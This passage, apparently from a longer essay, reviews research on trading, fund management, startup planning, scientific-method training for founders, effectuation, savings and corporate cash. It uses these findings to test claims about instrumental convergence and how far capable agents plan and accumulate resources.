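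The guessing game, in which the target is two-thirds of the average guess, measures how many steps people take in reasoning about others. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If everyone else has worked that out, the best guess is about 22, and so on towards zero. Angrisani and colleagues found that professionals who took one to three steps earned 17% more in the trading game than those who took none, and those who took more than three earned 31% more. They earned more by buying at low prices and selling at high ones, not by predicting the asset's payments better. Intelligence and cognitive reflection predicted profits among students but not among professionals. The students' results in the guessing game had little relation to their profits.

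Range restriction may explain part of this reversal, because banks may hire mainly people who do well on such tests. In *Good Thinking or Gut Feeling?*, Thoma, White and colleagues (2015) found that traders score higher on cognitive reflection than other bank employees or people outside finance.

This is one of the clearer signs that something like planning distinguishes better traders among competent people. However, the steps in the guessing game are about other people's beliefs, not future events, so they are only loosely related to planning depth in chess. An experiment in which small groups trade one asset for ten short periods is also very different from a career in a bank.

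In *Thinking, feeling and deciding*, Fenton-O'Creevy, Soane and colleagues (2010) studied how traders manage their emotions at work. They interviewed 118 traders at four investment banks in London and used pay to measure performance because the banks kept trading profits secret. They compared the 38 who earned more than £500,000 a year with 15 who had over ten years' experience but earned less than £300,000.

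The experienced but lower-paid traders tended to suppress bad feelings or avoid the situations that caused them. One said that after a few wrong decisions a trader might not take a risk for a month. The highest-paid traders more often changed how they thought about a loss or turned their attention to the next opportunity. The two groups were equally likely to rely on intuition, but the highest-paid traders were more likely to ask where a hunch came from and check it against other evidence. This use of intuition resembles Gobet's account of how chess masters combine recognition with search.

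One of the top earners described holding positions while his desk was down by nearly $100 million and his chief executive was calling. The positions made money the next year. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues see such persistence as tolerating bad feelings for a long-term goal. But a trader who held on and kept losing would probably not have been in the highest-paid group, or even still at the bank. Pay also depends on luck and on which market a trader works in, and the traders explained their methods after they knew the results.

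### Patient funds and high-frequency firms

If looking further ahead helps traders, investors who hold shares for a long time might do better. Martijn Cremers and Ankur Pareek tested this in *Patient Capital Outperformance* (2016). Among funds whose holdings differed greatly from their benchmark index, those that held shares for more than two years beat that index by over 2% a year on average. Funds that traded frequently generally did worse than their benchmarks.

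Funds that held shares for a long time but stayed close to the index also underperformed, so patience alone wasn't enough. Cremers and Pareek suggest that few investors are both willing to differ from the market and able to wait, which leaves opportunities for those who are. A manager with impatient clients may see just as far ahead but be unable to act on it, because clients can withdraw their money before a good idea pays off. The advantage may therefore come from patient clients rather than better foresight.

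High-frequency trading firms are at the other extreme. They use computers that react to prices in a tiny fraction of a second, and they often hold an asset only briefly. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2019), Matthew Baron and colleagues studied such firms in the Swedish stock market. The faster firms performed much better, and their speed relative to rivals mattered rather than their absolute speed. Firms that moved up the speed ranking by upgrading their computer connections at the exchange then improved their results. This is nearly a winner-take-all contest, because only the first firm to reach a mispriced order gets it.

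How long a trade lasts is a poor measure of how far ahead the trader plans. A firm may spend years and a lot of money on faster equipment and better programs so that it can make trades lasting less than a second. It has to predict what its rivals will build and whether its advantage will last long enough to pay for the investment. The program that makes the trades only has to follow a learned policy, as a chess master does in a memorised opening, so someone who studies only the trades may miss the firm's planning.

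People can also hold an investment for a long time with little planning. Someone who buys an index fund at 25 and leaves it alone until 65 has a holding period of forty years, but may have spent no more than ten minutes thinking about it.

### Fund managers who fall behind

New investors put their money mainly into the funds at the top of the annual rankings. A manager who is behind in June may therefore have good reason to take more risk, because the fund will attract little money unless it catches up. Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks tested this in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996) with data on 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased the variability of their returns in the following months by more than funds that were ahead.

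This pattern is more revealing than the boldness of winners. A naturally reckless manager would take risks in both halves of the year, so a manager who takes more risk only when behind seems to be responding to consequences. This could still be a habit, like a losing football team sending everyone forward in the last minutes.

Later researchers had trouble confirming the pattern. Jeffrey Busse repeated the analysis with daily returns in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2001) and did not find it. He attributed the earlier result to biases in estimating risk from monthly returns, which give only a few observations for each half of the year.

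In *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking* (2009), Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele offered a reason why the evidence was so mixed. Managers who are behind may want to catch up to earn a bonus, but they may also fear that another bad result will cost them their job. When the risk of dismissal was high, mostly after the market had fallen, managers who were behind took less risk than the leaders, and when it was low, they took more. If this explanation is right, managers adjust their bets to what they stand to gain or lose, and they take less risk when a bad result could end their chance to compete next year.

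## Business plans, experiments and the success of startups

A company can take ten years to succeed or fail, so founders wait much longer than traders to find out whether they were right. Foresight may therefore matter more in business than in trading. But people use the word "planning" for at least three different things that founders do.

Founders may write a business plan, test their reasoning about why the business should work, or have a long-term aim, and they can do any one of these without the others. A business plan is a document that describes the market, the product, the money they need and the growth they expect. A baker who needs a loan may fill in a business-plan template in an afternoon without testing whether the bakery should work. Someone determined to own the country's largest chain of bakeries may not know what to do after opening the first shop.

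Reasoning about causes and testing that reasoning is the closest of the three to consequentialist planning. There is little evidence on long-term aims. Robert Baum and Edwin Locke (2004) followed the heads of 229 woodworking firms for six years and found that firms grew faster when their heads had higher growth goals. But people may also set high goals because they can tell their firm has good prospects.

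### Written business plans

*Does business planning facilitate the development of new ventures?* (Delmar and Shane, 2003) studied 223 new ventures in Sweden. Founders who planned were less likely to give up, and they developed their products faster. A founder might write a plan only because the business is already going well, so Delmar and Shane recorded when each activity took place and related planning to what happened afterwards.

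Honig and Karlsson (2004), in *Institutional forces and the written business plan*, came to the opposite conclusion. Over two years, they followed 396 people who were starting businesses and found no evidence that those who wrote plans were more profitable. Founders seemed to write plans largely because someone required it or because others were doing it. However, *Revisiting the influence of institutional forces on the written business plan* re-analysed the study and found that the finding of no effect on performance did not hold up, and that plans did affect survival.

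*Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?* (Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa, 2010) is a meta-analysis of studies covering more than 11,000 small firms. Planning helped on average, but it helped new firms less than established ones, which makes sense because new firms have less information to plan with. Most of the original studies didn't account for the possibility that planners differ from other founders to begin with, and combining the studies can't remove any bias this caused.

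*Are formal planners more likely to achieve new venture viability?* (Greene and Hopp, 2017) examines that possibility using data on 1,088 Americans starting businesses. About a quarter wrote a formal plan. Founders looking for outside finance were 19 percentage points more likely to write one, and two extra years of education added about 5 points. Founders who wanted fast growth or had an innovative product also planned more. Education and a need for finance also predicted success, so simply comparing founders who wrote plans with those who didn't would overstate the effect of plans.

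Greene and Hopp therefore matched each planner with a non-planner who was similar in education, experience, ambition, hours worked, team size and so on. They counted a business as viable if its monthly revenue exceeded its expenses, including the managers' salaries, in at least six of twelve months. Only 22% of all founders met this standard. Planners were 16 percentage points more likely to meet it than their matches, and other statistical methods gave estimates between 11 and 21 points. Because the data covered the same founders over several years, Greene and Hopp could treat the plan as coming before the success.

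Matching controls only for traits that researchers have measured. Well-organised people, for example, may be more likely both to write plans and to run a viable business. Greene and Hopp calculated that a hidden trait would have to raise the odds of planning and of viability by more than 90% each to explain away their result. That would be a large effect, though perhaps not an impossible one.

Their estimate is similar to earlier ones. By their account, Honig and Karlsson's data imply that planning raised survival by about 11 points, and Brinckmann and colleagues found an effect of about 13 points on the growth of new ventures. So written plans probably help a little.

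It is less clear why writing a plan helps. In *Judging a business by its cover*, Karlsson and Honig followed six companies for five years and found that founders who wrote plans never updated them and rarely looked at them again. If that is typical, the document itself can't guide many decisions. Founders may still benefit from the thinking they do while writing it, or from the loan it helps them get. However, Greene and Hopp found a benefit even after allowing for the need for finance. Greene (2018) reports from a follow-up study that founders do better if they time the plan to fit with other work on the business instead of writing it first.

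### Teaching founders to think like scientists

Randomised trials avoid the problem of who chooses to plan, because researchers assign founders to training at random. A group based mainly in Italy has run a series of such trials on what it calls the scientific approach. A founder who follows it works out a theory of why the business should succeed, derives predictions that could prove false, tests them, and changes or drops the idea if the predictions fail.

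The first trial gave 116 Italian startups ten training sessions. Gambardella, Camuffo and Cordova described it in a 2017 working paper, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making*, and published it with a fourth co-author in 2020. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues added three more trials in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (2024), for a total of 759 firms.

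The control group also received a full course, with the same instructors and number of sessions as the trained group. Both groups learned to describe their business on a one-page chart called the business model canvas, and to gather evidence with interviews, surveys and experiments. The control group could use these tools however they liked, but the trained group had to use the chart to set out a theory and the surveys to test it.

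*Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes* (Coali, Gambardella and Novelli, 2024) gives the example of a laundry service in Milan. The founder believes that couples in which both partners work long hours would pay more for a laundry that stays open late. A founder in the control group might ask customers what they want and offer whatever is most popular. A trained founder would first write down a prediction, for example that at least half of such couples want a laundry that opens late, and then survey a representative sample. If the couples like the late hours but won't travel to a collection point, the founder can keep that part of the theory and replace the collection point with home delivery.

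The table gives the difference between trained and control firms in each trial.

| Trial | Firms | Chance of dropping the project | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +€10,800 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +€1,500 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | +€3,300 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | +€12,200 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | +€7,000 |

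About a third of firms dropped their projects during the study, so an increase of nearly 10 percentage points is substantial. Trained founders also gave up about 2.7 weeks sooner on average. Overall, they didn't make major changes to what their firm offered, or to whom, more often. But they were 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one such change and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two.

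Camuffo and colleagues explain this pattern with two effects of having a theory. A theory helps founders rank their ideas in advance, so they try the best ones early and expect less from the ideas that remain after a change or two. It also makes them more aware of how an idea could fail, so they want better evidence before they commit to it. The second effect seems to have more influence on whether founders drop a project, since otherwise trained founders would have dropped fewer projects because their ideas were better.

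The revenue result is less secure. The firms averaged under €16,000 over a follow-up of at most 16 months, and many earned nothing. One firm earned €1.49 million of the total of about €12 million. If that firm was in the trained group, it alone raised the group's average by about €3,900, more than half of the €7,000 effect. If it was in the control group, training raised the other firms' average revenue by more than €7,000.

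The training also changed founders' habits only modestly. Research assistants phoned the founders about once a month and scored how scientifically they made decisions, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average score was 2.2, and training raised it by 0.3. If the training affected revenue only by changing how founders made decisions, a one-point increase would raise revenue by about €20,000. But the training may have affected revenue in other ways, since being told to test ideas could also make founders work harder.

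### Whether dropping more ideas is a good thing

These trials contrast awkwardly with the research on written plans. Delmar and Shane saw it as a benefit that planners gave up less often, while the trial researchers saw it as a benefit that trained founders gave up more often. Both could be right if plans help people carry out good ideas and tests help them recognise bad ones. But someone who defends planning whether it makes founders persist or quit needs other evidence that the founders are making the right choice.

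Coali and colleagues tested whether the training only made founders too critical, using the 382 founders in the second Milan trial and the Turin trial. If it did, trained founders would drop some good projects, so the projects they dropped should be better than those the control group dropped. Two outside measures, experts' ratings and success in raising money, showed no such difference. Trained founders also lowered their estimates of a project's value before they dropped it, which suggests that they were responding to evidence rather than running out of money.

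About five years after the training, the control group had dropped more projects than the trained group. Trained founders had come up with more new ideas, and a larger share of their projects had led to a company launch. So the training seems to have hastened many failures that would have happened anyway.

A trial in the United States found a similar pattern with more general training. Lee, Floyd and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of education on entrepreneurship activity*, gave some of 553 science and technology startups a short, intensive course like those that startup accelerators offer. Trained firms were more likely to close and closed sooner. Those that survived raised more money and employed more people than surviving control firms, but removing weak firms raises the average of the survivors even if the course does nothing for them. Unlike the Italian founders, who had more new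 ideas, trained founders were less likely to start another company after closing the first.

Training can also come too early. *When do Entrepreneurs Benefit from Acting Like Scientists?* (Novelli and Spina, 2021) found that training in the London trial helped firms whose strategy was already well developed, because they used it to make small improvements. Founders with less developed firms began to question the basis of their business, and in the short run they did worse than the control group.

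### Theory compared with trial and error

*Unleashing the value of a "scientific approach" to entrepreneurship* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Teodorovicz, 2026) summarises newer trials that test which part of the training matters. In Tanzania, Agarwal and colleagues taught some founders to build a theory before testing it and others to experiment rapidly. The two groups were equally likely to drop their projects, but the founders who started with a theory made about $1,500 more profit. The analysis covered only 151 founders.

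In 2025, Camuffo, Gambardella and Jannace published a working paper on a much larger set of eight trials, which involved 1,556 founders in countries including China, India, Colombia and Britain. Founders who learned to combine theory with experiments had 1.7 times the sales growth of those who learned only to experiment. Experiments alone brought no clear short-term benefit.

This bears on the dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics, because a founder with a theory predicts what an action will do and why, while one who experiments without a theory is closer to following a rule of thumb. It is also some of the best causal evidence from any of these contests that more consequentialist thinking improves results, since researchers studying chess and poker have mostly compared people who already differ in skill.

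However, most of the trials come from a small network of researchers who developed the approach, as Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 commentary. They warn against prescribing it too widely, and suggest that other methods may work better when it is easy to find out what customers want or when goals and partners are still changing. They also say the programme began as a search for a routine that would help a broad population of founders, since people with exceptional foresight are rare. The trials therefore show what happens when ordinary founders reason more carefully, but provide much less evidence about how exceptional founders reason.

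### Effectuation and the study of expert founders

Saras Sarasvathy, a researcher on entrepreneurship, studied exceptional founders and concluded that they avoid prediction. In 2001 she described "effectuation", in which founders start with who they are, what they know and whom they know, then ask what they could do with these. The usual alternative, which she calls causation, starts with a chosen goal and looks for the best means of reaching it. She compares causation to a cook who picks a menu and shops for the ingredients, and effectuation to one who makes something from what is already in the cupboards.

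Effectual founders also decide how much to invest based on what they could bear to lose rather than what they expect to earn. A founder who relies on prediction and has an idea for a language school would estimate the number of students, fees and costs, and invest if the expected profit were high enough. An effectual founder with the same idea might decide that she could bear to lose $5,000 and six months of evenings, and then see how far that gets her. She would look for partners who will commit something of their own, and adapt the project to what they want. If a partner owns a hotel, the school may turn into a training business for hotel staff.

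To see how experts think, Sarasvathy used de Groot's method from his studies of chess players. She asked 27 founders to think aloud for about two hours while they made ten decisions about a new company that would sell an imaginary computer game. All had at least ten years' full-time experience and had taken at least one company public. More than 63% of them used effectual reasoning over three-quarters of the time. Sarasvathy and three colleagues later gave the same problems to 37 business students. The students mostly accepted the market research in the materials and tried to predict from it, whereas the experts tended to distrust it.

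This appears to be evidence against the idea that the best founders look furthest ahead, but the very successful founders differed from the students in age, wealth and contacts as well as in skill. Starting from what you have is more attractive when you have a lot. The founders were also chosen because they had succeeded, so effectuation could be equally common among experienced founders who failed. Business schools teach students to analyse market research, so the students may have been applying what they had learned in class.

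A 2009 meta-analysis by Stuart Read, Michael Song and Willem Smit covered 9,897 new ventures. It found that using existing means, forming partnerships and taking advantage of surprises were all associated with better performance, but found no reliable benefit from limiting investment to an affordable loss. The original studies had not set out to measure effectuation, so Read and colleagues had to decide which of the studies' measures resembled it. A founder's experience, for example, could count as part of her means, but almost any theory of business would predict that experienced founders do better.

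Critics including Richard Arend argued in 2015 that the theory was underdeveloped and insufficiently tested. Greene and Hopp add that its supporters rarely separate the benefits of improvising from those of the improviser's experience.

According to Camuffo and colleagues, Gambardella and Messinese randomly assigned 308 Italian founders in 2020 to training in effectuation, training in the scientific approach or a general course. Compared with the general course, the scientific training made founders 6.4 percentage points more likely to drop their projects, and effectuation made them 5.3 points less likely, though the evidence for the second figure is weaker. These results fit the theories, because someone who adapts a project to whatever partners want has less reason to abandon it, but they don't show which founders made the right decision.

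Effectuation still involves consequentialist thinking. The language teacher works out what she would lose if the school failed, and chooses partners partly for what they will contribute. She looks fewer steps ahead than a founder with a ten-year forecast, but she takes more care to avoid ruin and keeps more possible businesses open. If Sarasvathy is right about experts, they plan less deeply than the simplest version of the claim about powerful agents predicts, but they preserve options much as it predicts.

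### How much fast-growing companies planned

Amar Bhidé provides the best-known evidence that successful founders plan little. For *The Origin and Evolution of New Businesses* (2000), he interviewed the founders of 100 companies on *Inc.* magazine's 1989 list of the 500 fastest-growing private companies in the United States. Of these founders, 41% had started without any business plan, 26% had only a rough sketch, 5% had prepared financial projections for investors, and 28% had written a full plan.

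These figures are less surprising when compared with Greene and Hopp's data, in which about 25% of ordinary founders wrote a formal plan. Among the founders of Bhidé's fast-growing companies, 28% did, though with only 100 companies that figure could easily be nine points too high or too low. The comparison is rough because the two groups started their businesses some twenty years apart and the definitions of a plan differ. Still, it gives no sign that founders of fast-growing companies plan much more or much less than other founders.

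A founder without a formal document may still have planned. Of the 819 people in Greene and Hopp's study who had no formal plan, 385 had an informal one and 159 had an unwritten one. Some of Bhidé's founders must also have had informal or unwritten plans.

Bhidé thinks these founders had good reasons not to plan more. Most started small, in fast-changing markets, with little of their own money and none from investors. Research in such a market is often unreliable, and it can cost more than trying the idea and failing. He expects more planning where the investment is large. This fits Greene and Hopp's finding that founders plan more when they need outside money and less when they have more savings in the business. A founder who works out that further planning isn't worth the time is much like a chess player who moves quickly because further thought wouldn't change the move.

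### Very large successes

Companies must grow rapidly to make the *Inc.* list, but most that make it are still far from the top of the distribution. Most other studies use a much lower threshold for success. A corner shop that covers its costs and pays its manager is viable by Greene and Hopp's definition, and the average firm in the four European trials earned less in total than many people earn in a year. By contrast, a tiny fraction of Y Combinator's companies account for most of the value of the whole group.

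If March's argument about reliability applies here, careful testing could weed out strange ideas that might have become enormous companies. Coali and colleagues found that trained founders didn't discard better projects. But the researchers judged quality by experts' ratings and investors' decisions, and experts and investors may overlook the same strange ideas. If one project in a thousand becomes a huge success, a sample of 382 will probably contain none.

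Some evidence points the other way. *Small changes with big impact* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Spina, 2020) describes a trial in which trained firms were no more likely than others to start earning revenue within a year and a half, but had higher average revenue. That would happen if the training mainly helped the more successful firms earn more. But the sums were small, and a few lucky firms could produce the same pattern.

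A trial large enough to settle the matter would be very expensive. If one founder in 1,000 achieves a huge success and training doubles that chance, researchers would need about 47,000 founders and perhaps ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trials described here involved fewer than 3,500 founders in all.

Researchers could run a cheaper study with an accelerator. It would record how 4,000 founders reasoned when they arrived, then compare the 20 most successful with the rest ten years later. That sample would be large enough to detect a difference in planning of about 0.6 standard deviations, slightly larger than most of the differences Güllich and colleagues found between world-class performers and those just below them. The comparison couldn't establish that planning caused the success, though.

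## Saving, cash reserves and open options in business

Founders' plans are hard to observe, but tax records and balance sheets show fairly reliably how much money people and companies have. Business is therefore a good place to study resource accumulation. It also offers evidence on option preservation, since a company with cash can decide later how to use it.

### Patience and wealth

Economic theory predicts that patient people will end up richer because they spend less early in life. *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 3,620 Danes aged about 32 to 42. In an online experiment with real money, participants divided ten blocks of points between a payment in 8 weeks and one in 16 weeks. Each block they postponed grew by 5% to 25%, depending on the question. The researchers measured patience as the share of blocks a person postponed, and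 linked it to official records of the person's wealth.

From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third consistently ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth for their age than the least patient third. The gap in wealth rank between the lowest and highest possible patience scores was 11.4 percentiles. Patience predicted wealth about as well as education did, and about half as well as parents' wealth did.

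Nobody can assign patience at random, so other differences might explain the gap. For example, patient people may earn more or have richer parents. But when Epper and colleagues controlled for 70 such variables, the gap only fell to 8.5 percentiles. Wealth might also make people patient, since it is easier to wait for money you don't need. The researchers therefore used an old survey that asked 2,548 other Danes about patience when they were 18 to 21. The patient ones were also richer about thirty years later. This makes it less likely that wealth caused the patience, though families could still pass on both.

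The effect is modest for any one person, as patience alone accounted for only about 1% of the variation in wealth rank. The study is also of little use for understanding the extremely rich. A participant richer than 95% of the others had about 2.4 million kroner ($370,000), and the largest fortunes come mostly from owning companies, not from saving part of a salary.

Patience is also different from foresight. In the model behind the study, everyone plans their lifetime spending perfectly, and people differ only in how much they care about later years. Someone who would rather spend money at 25 can plan just as well as a saver and still be poorer at 40. So these results reflect what people want more than how well they plan, whereas instrumental convergence predicts that agents will gather resources whatever their goals are.

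### Whether cash helps a company beat its rivals

Holding cash costs companies money, because cash earns less than other investments and the interest may be taxed twice. But it lets them pay their bills and take opportunities without raising money from outsiders, who may charge a lot or refuse. Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues (1999), in *The determinants and implications of corporate cash holdings*, found that listed American companies broadly held cash in line with this trade-off between 1971 and 1994. Companies with good growth prospects and unpredictable income held more cash relative to their other assets. Large companies and those with high credit ratings, which can borrow more easily, held less.

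However, successful companies accumulated more cash than the trade-off could justify, so winners may be rich in cash simply because they won. Companies with excess cash also didn't seem to be saving for a major plan, since they spent only slightly more than others on new projects and acquisitions. When they lost a lot of their excess cash, they had usually spent it covering operating losses.

Frésard (2010), in *Financial Strength and Product Market Behavior*, tried to separate the effect of cash on success from the effect of success on cash. One method used the tangibility of a company's assets, because a company with land and factories can borrow against them and so has less need for cash. If tangible assets affect market share only by making it easier to raise money, the differences in cash that come from tangibility can be used to estimate the effect of cash on market share. By this estimate,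 a company with one standard deviation more cash than its rivals increased its market share by 2.9% over the next two years, which would take a company with 10% of its market to about 10.3%.

The assumption may be wrong, because a company that mainly owns patents and software might grow faster for other reasons. Frésard therefore also looked at industries where large import tariff cuts had suddenly increased foreign competition. Companies had to face the new rivals with the cash they already held, and those with more cash did better. The two methods have different weaknesses but give the same result, so cash probably does help.

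Cash reserves helped companies about twice as much in competitive markets as in markets with few firms, and they helped more when rivals were short of money. Frésard's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Corporate Cash Holdings* (2009), found that cash-rich companies gained market share partly by spending their reserves on equipment, research and staff. Their reserves also discouraged new competitors from entering and existing ones from expanding. Companies seem to be aware of the danger from cash-rich rivals. *The Influence of Product Market Dynamics on the Firm's Cash Holdings*, by Haushalter, Klasa and Maxwell, found that companies hold more cash when their investment opportunities overlap more with those of their rivals.

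Bostrom thought that extra resources might not be worth pursuing for an agent that competes with others of similar power. Among companies, though, competition seems to make cash reserves more valuable. The advantage comes from having more cash than rivals, so much of it might disappear if every company in an industry doubled its reserves.

The most successful companies hold a lot of cash. *Why companies are hoarding cash and what it means for investors*, an article by Market Index, puts excess corporate cash at roughly $2.1 trillion, and ten companies hold a quarter of it. The investment research group Counterpoint Global defines excess cash as what a company could pay out without disrupting its operations or investment plans, which is very close to the definition of resource accumulation used here. But very large companies have a lot of everything, and some of their cash piled up for tax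 reasons. Frésard's thesis notes that American multinationals kept foreign earnings as cash because they would have owed tax on bringing the money home.

### *Great by Choice* and the halo effect

The best-known claim that outstanding companies save more comes from the business bestseller *Great by Choice* (Collins and Hansen, 2011). Collins and Hansen screened 20,400 companies in 11 rounds to find those that had started out small or young, faced a turbulent industry, and beaten that industry's stock market returns at least tenfold over 15 years or more. The seven that remained were Amgen, Biomet, Intel, Microsoft, Progressive Insurance, Southwest Airlines and Stryker. Collins and Hansen matched each one with a company that had similar opportunities in the same industry at the same time but did not become great. Southwest's match, for example, was Pacific Southwest Airlines, which had the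 same business model.

The seven winners held 3 to 10 times as much cash relative to their assets as the median company in a large sample. They also held more than the companies they were matched with 80% of the time, and the pattern was already there in the first five years after they went public. On 11 September 2001, Southwest had $1 billion in cash. It kept all its flights and staff while other airlines cut back, and it was the only major American airline to make a profit in 2002.

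The comparison with the median company means little, because five of the seven winners were in technology or healthcare. In 2024 the median ratio of cash to assets was about 39% in healthcare and 23% in information technology, but only 4% in energy, according to Market Index. The comparison with the matched companies is better because it holds the industry constant. But it includes only seven pairs, and a company's cash in one year depends heavily on its cash the year before, so hundreds of balance sheets from 14 companies are much weaker evidence than they seem. Some winners may also have been doing better than their matches before they went public, in which case their success could explain their cash.

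Collins and Hansen also found that the winners took fewer risks. They judged that 10% of 59 decisions by the winners could have killed or badly damaged the company, compared with 36% of 55 decisions by the matched companies.

This finding is vulnerable to the halo effect, the tendency to judge particular qualities from an overall impression. Phil Rosenzweig, a management scholar, had already criticised earlier business bestsellers on these grounds. McKinsey Quarterly's *The halo effect, and other managerial delusions* illustrates the criticism with Cisco, a maker of networking equipment. When Cisco was growing fast in the late 1990s, journalists and researchers praised its strategy and how it handled acquisitions. After its share price collapsed, many of the same people called the strategy flawed and the acquisitions haphazard, though the company had hardly changed. A study that relies on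 press articles and interviews from such periods may only show how people describe successful companies.

The halo effect can't explain the finding about reserves, because cash on a balance sheet doesn't depend on anyone's impression. But the halo effect could easily affect the finding about risk, because someone has to judge whether a bold acquisition might have destroyed the company, and that is much easier to believe of a company that later failed.

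Rosenzweig also objected to picking companies because they had succeeded. Such companies are likely to regress to the mean, as those in *Built to Last*, an earlier book that Collins co-wrote, seem to have done. The finance magazine *CFO* reported that only 8 of 17 companies checked beat the stock market in the five years after the study ended, about what one would expect from chance. Collins and Hansen compare their winners to a sports dynasty, whose later decline doesn't erase its best years. This is reasonable, but testing whether large reserves cause success would require picking companies by their reserves and seeing what happens next.

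Collins rejects the idea that such companies are just lucky. In an interview (Colvin, 2011, *Jim Collins*), he discussed the argument that if a stadium full of people flip coins, a few will get ten heads in a row. He thought this might be partly true in finance, but not for companies that outperform their industries for 15 years or more. Yet if 20,400 people each flipped a coin 11 times, about ten would get heads every time, so finding seven extraordinary companies among 20,400 doesn't rule out luck. The evidence against luck is stronger than this comparison suggests, though, because many of the 20,400 were never candidates. Some were too large at the start, for example, or in calm industries.

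Even if the finding is right, it may depend on the long period studied, just as Kelly bettors need enough flips to overtake people who bet everything. A list of the companies that grew most over two years might well include far more that had spent everything they had.

### Founders who keep control

Control is a resource, like money, and founders often have to give up one to get the other. Noam Wasserman calls this the choice between being rich and being king. His study *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017) examined whether the founders of 6,130 American startups were still chief executive and still controlled the board. Each form of control was associated with a valuation 17% to 22% lower.

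Keeping control makes it harder for a founder to grow a company, because those who can supply the money and talented people it needs usually want a say in return. Suppose a founder can keep all of a company worth $2 million, or accept investors and end up with 20% of one worth $50 million. If she accepts, her stake will be worth $10 million instead of $2 million, but the investors will be able to fire her. She can't maximise both wealth and control, so she can't decide just by following the advice to gather resources. Her choice depends on whether she wants the money or wants to run this particular company.

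These figures are correlations. Investors may be more willing to fund a company that already has an experienced outside manager, or founders may keep control mainly when nobody offers them much money for it. The pattern also may not hold at the very top. Mark Zuckerberg kept majority voting control of Facebook through special shares while it became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Founders of companies that successful can demand terms others can't, so among outliers, success may lead to control as well as wealth.

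### What an open option is worth

Suppose a project costs 60 and has a 10% chance of paying 400. Someone who pays the 60 at once will receive 40 on average, and so loses 20. Now suppose it is possible to pay 10 first to find out whether the project will work, and the other 50 only if the news is good. The investor always pays 10, and one time in ten also pays 50 and receives 400:

0.1 × (400 − 50) − 10 = 25.

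The project, its total cost and its chance of success are the same in both cases, but a loss of 20 has become a gain of 25. The difference is 45 because the investor saves 50 nine times out of ten.

Testing first often takes time, though, and a rival may take some of the market in the meantime. The last column of the table shows how much of the prize of 400 the investor could lose by waiting and still do best to test first.

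| Chance of success | Average gain from paying at once | Average gain from testing first | Loss from delay that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20 | 25 | 250 |
| 50% | 140 | 165 | 50 |
| 90% | 300 | 305 | 6 |

Testing is worthwhile when success is unlikely, even if waiting loses more than half of the prize. An investor who is nearly certain of success has little to learn, so committing at once is better than even a slight delay. Keeping options open is therefore worthwhile when people are very uncertain, can learn cheaply and won't lose much by waiting. The option also has to be one they would use, because someone who pays 10 for a test and then goes ahead whatever the result has wasted the money.

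Founders can keep an option of this kind open by staying in their jobs while they try out a business. In *Should I Quit My Day Job?* (2014), Joseph Raffiee and Jie Feng used a long-running survey of Americans to study this. People who first ran a business alongside a job and then went into it full-time were about a third less likely to give up the business than those who quit their jobs straight away. Raffiee and Feng think the main reason is what founders learn while they still have a salary.

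Filtering is a simpler reason to expect much the same result. People whose part-time business goes badly can keep their jobs and never go full-time, so they don't appear among the full-time founders who failed. Removing the weak businesses raises the average of the rest, as in the American trial of startup training. This filtering is what makes the option of starting part-time valuable, but it also means the result doesn't show that cautious people make better founders.

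### When it pays to give up options

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain an advantage by giving up options, if others can see them do it. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight.

Suppose a town's only cinema makes $3 million, but if a second one opens, each loses $1 million. If the first cinema can close at no cost, a rival may open, expecting the first to close rather than lose $1 million. Now suppose the first cinema has signed a lease that would cost $2 million to break. If a rival opens, the first will stay open and lose $1 million rather than close and lose $2 million. A rival who works this out stays away, and the first cinema keeps its $3 million.

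The lease only works if the rival knows about it, believes it is binding and hasn't already committed. If both companies sign such leases on the same day, both are stuck with losses. A company also gains nothing by giving up options when the outcome depends on something that commitment can't affect, such as the weather or the success rate of a new drug.

Cash can support a commitment as well as keep options open. Opler and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Jonathan Baskin, who argued that companies hold liquid assets partly to show that they will retaliate against a rival that moves into their market. A threat to start a price war, for example, isn't credible if the company lacks the money to fight one.

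Another argument for closing options early concerns network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. For example, people join a messaging service because their friends are on it. The first service to become large may take nearly the whole market, so a company that spends a year testing could lose most of it to a rival. In *Blitzscaling* (2018), Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, and Chris Yeh recommend putting speed ahead of efficiency in such markets, even when a company is unsure that its approach will work.

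Scaling up early looks doubtful as general advice. In *When Do Startups Scale?* (2024), Saerom Lee and J. Daniel Kim examined job advertisements from 38,217 startups. They took a startup's first advertisements for managers and salespeople as a sign that it had begun to scale up. Startups that began scaling within a year of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail. The link disappeared among startups that ran A/B tests, in which different users see different versions of a product. This fits the option calculation, since a founder who has already got good results from a cheap test loses less by committing early.

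These are again correlations, and a higher failure rate doesn't by itself make fast growth a mistake. If 40% more startups fail but three times as many become giants, investors who back hundreds of startups should prefer fast growth. An individual founder, who gets only a few attempts, might reasonably prefer slower growth.

According to *How to Manage Through Chaos* (Collins and Hansen, 2011), the companies in *Great by Choice* mostly chose slower growth. More than 100 cities asked Southwest for flights in 1996, and it added four. Stryker, a maker of medical equipment, aimed for 20% profit growth every year and deliberately avoided growing much faster than that, even though its direct rival outgrew it more than half the time. Airlines and makers of surgical equipment have much weaker network effects than messaging services, so a company that grows slowly is less likely to lose the whole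 market to a faster rival. Microsoft is the obvious exception among the seven, since people chose its software partly because others used it.

### Paying too much for open doors

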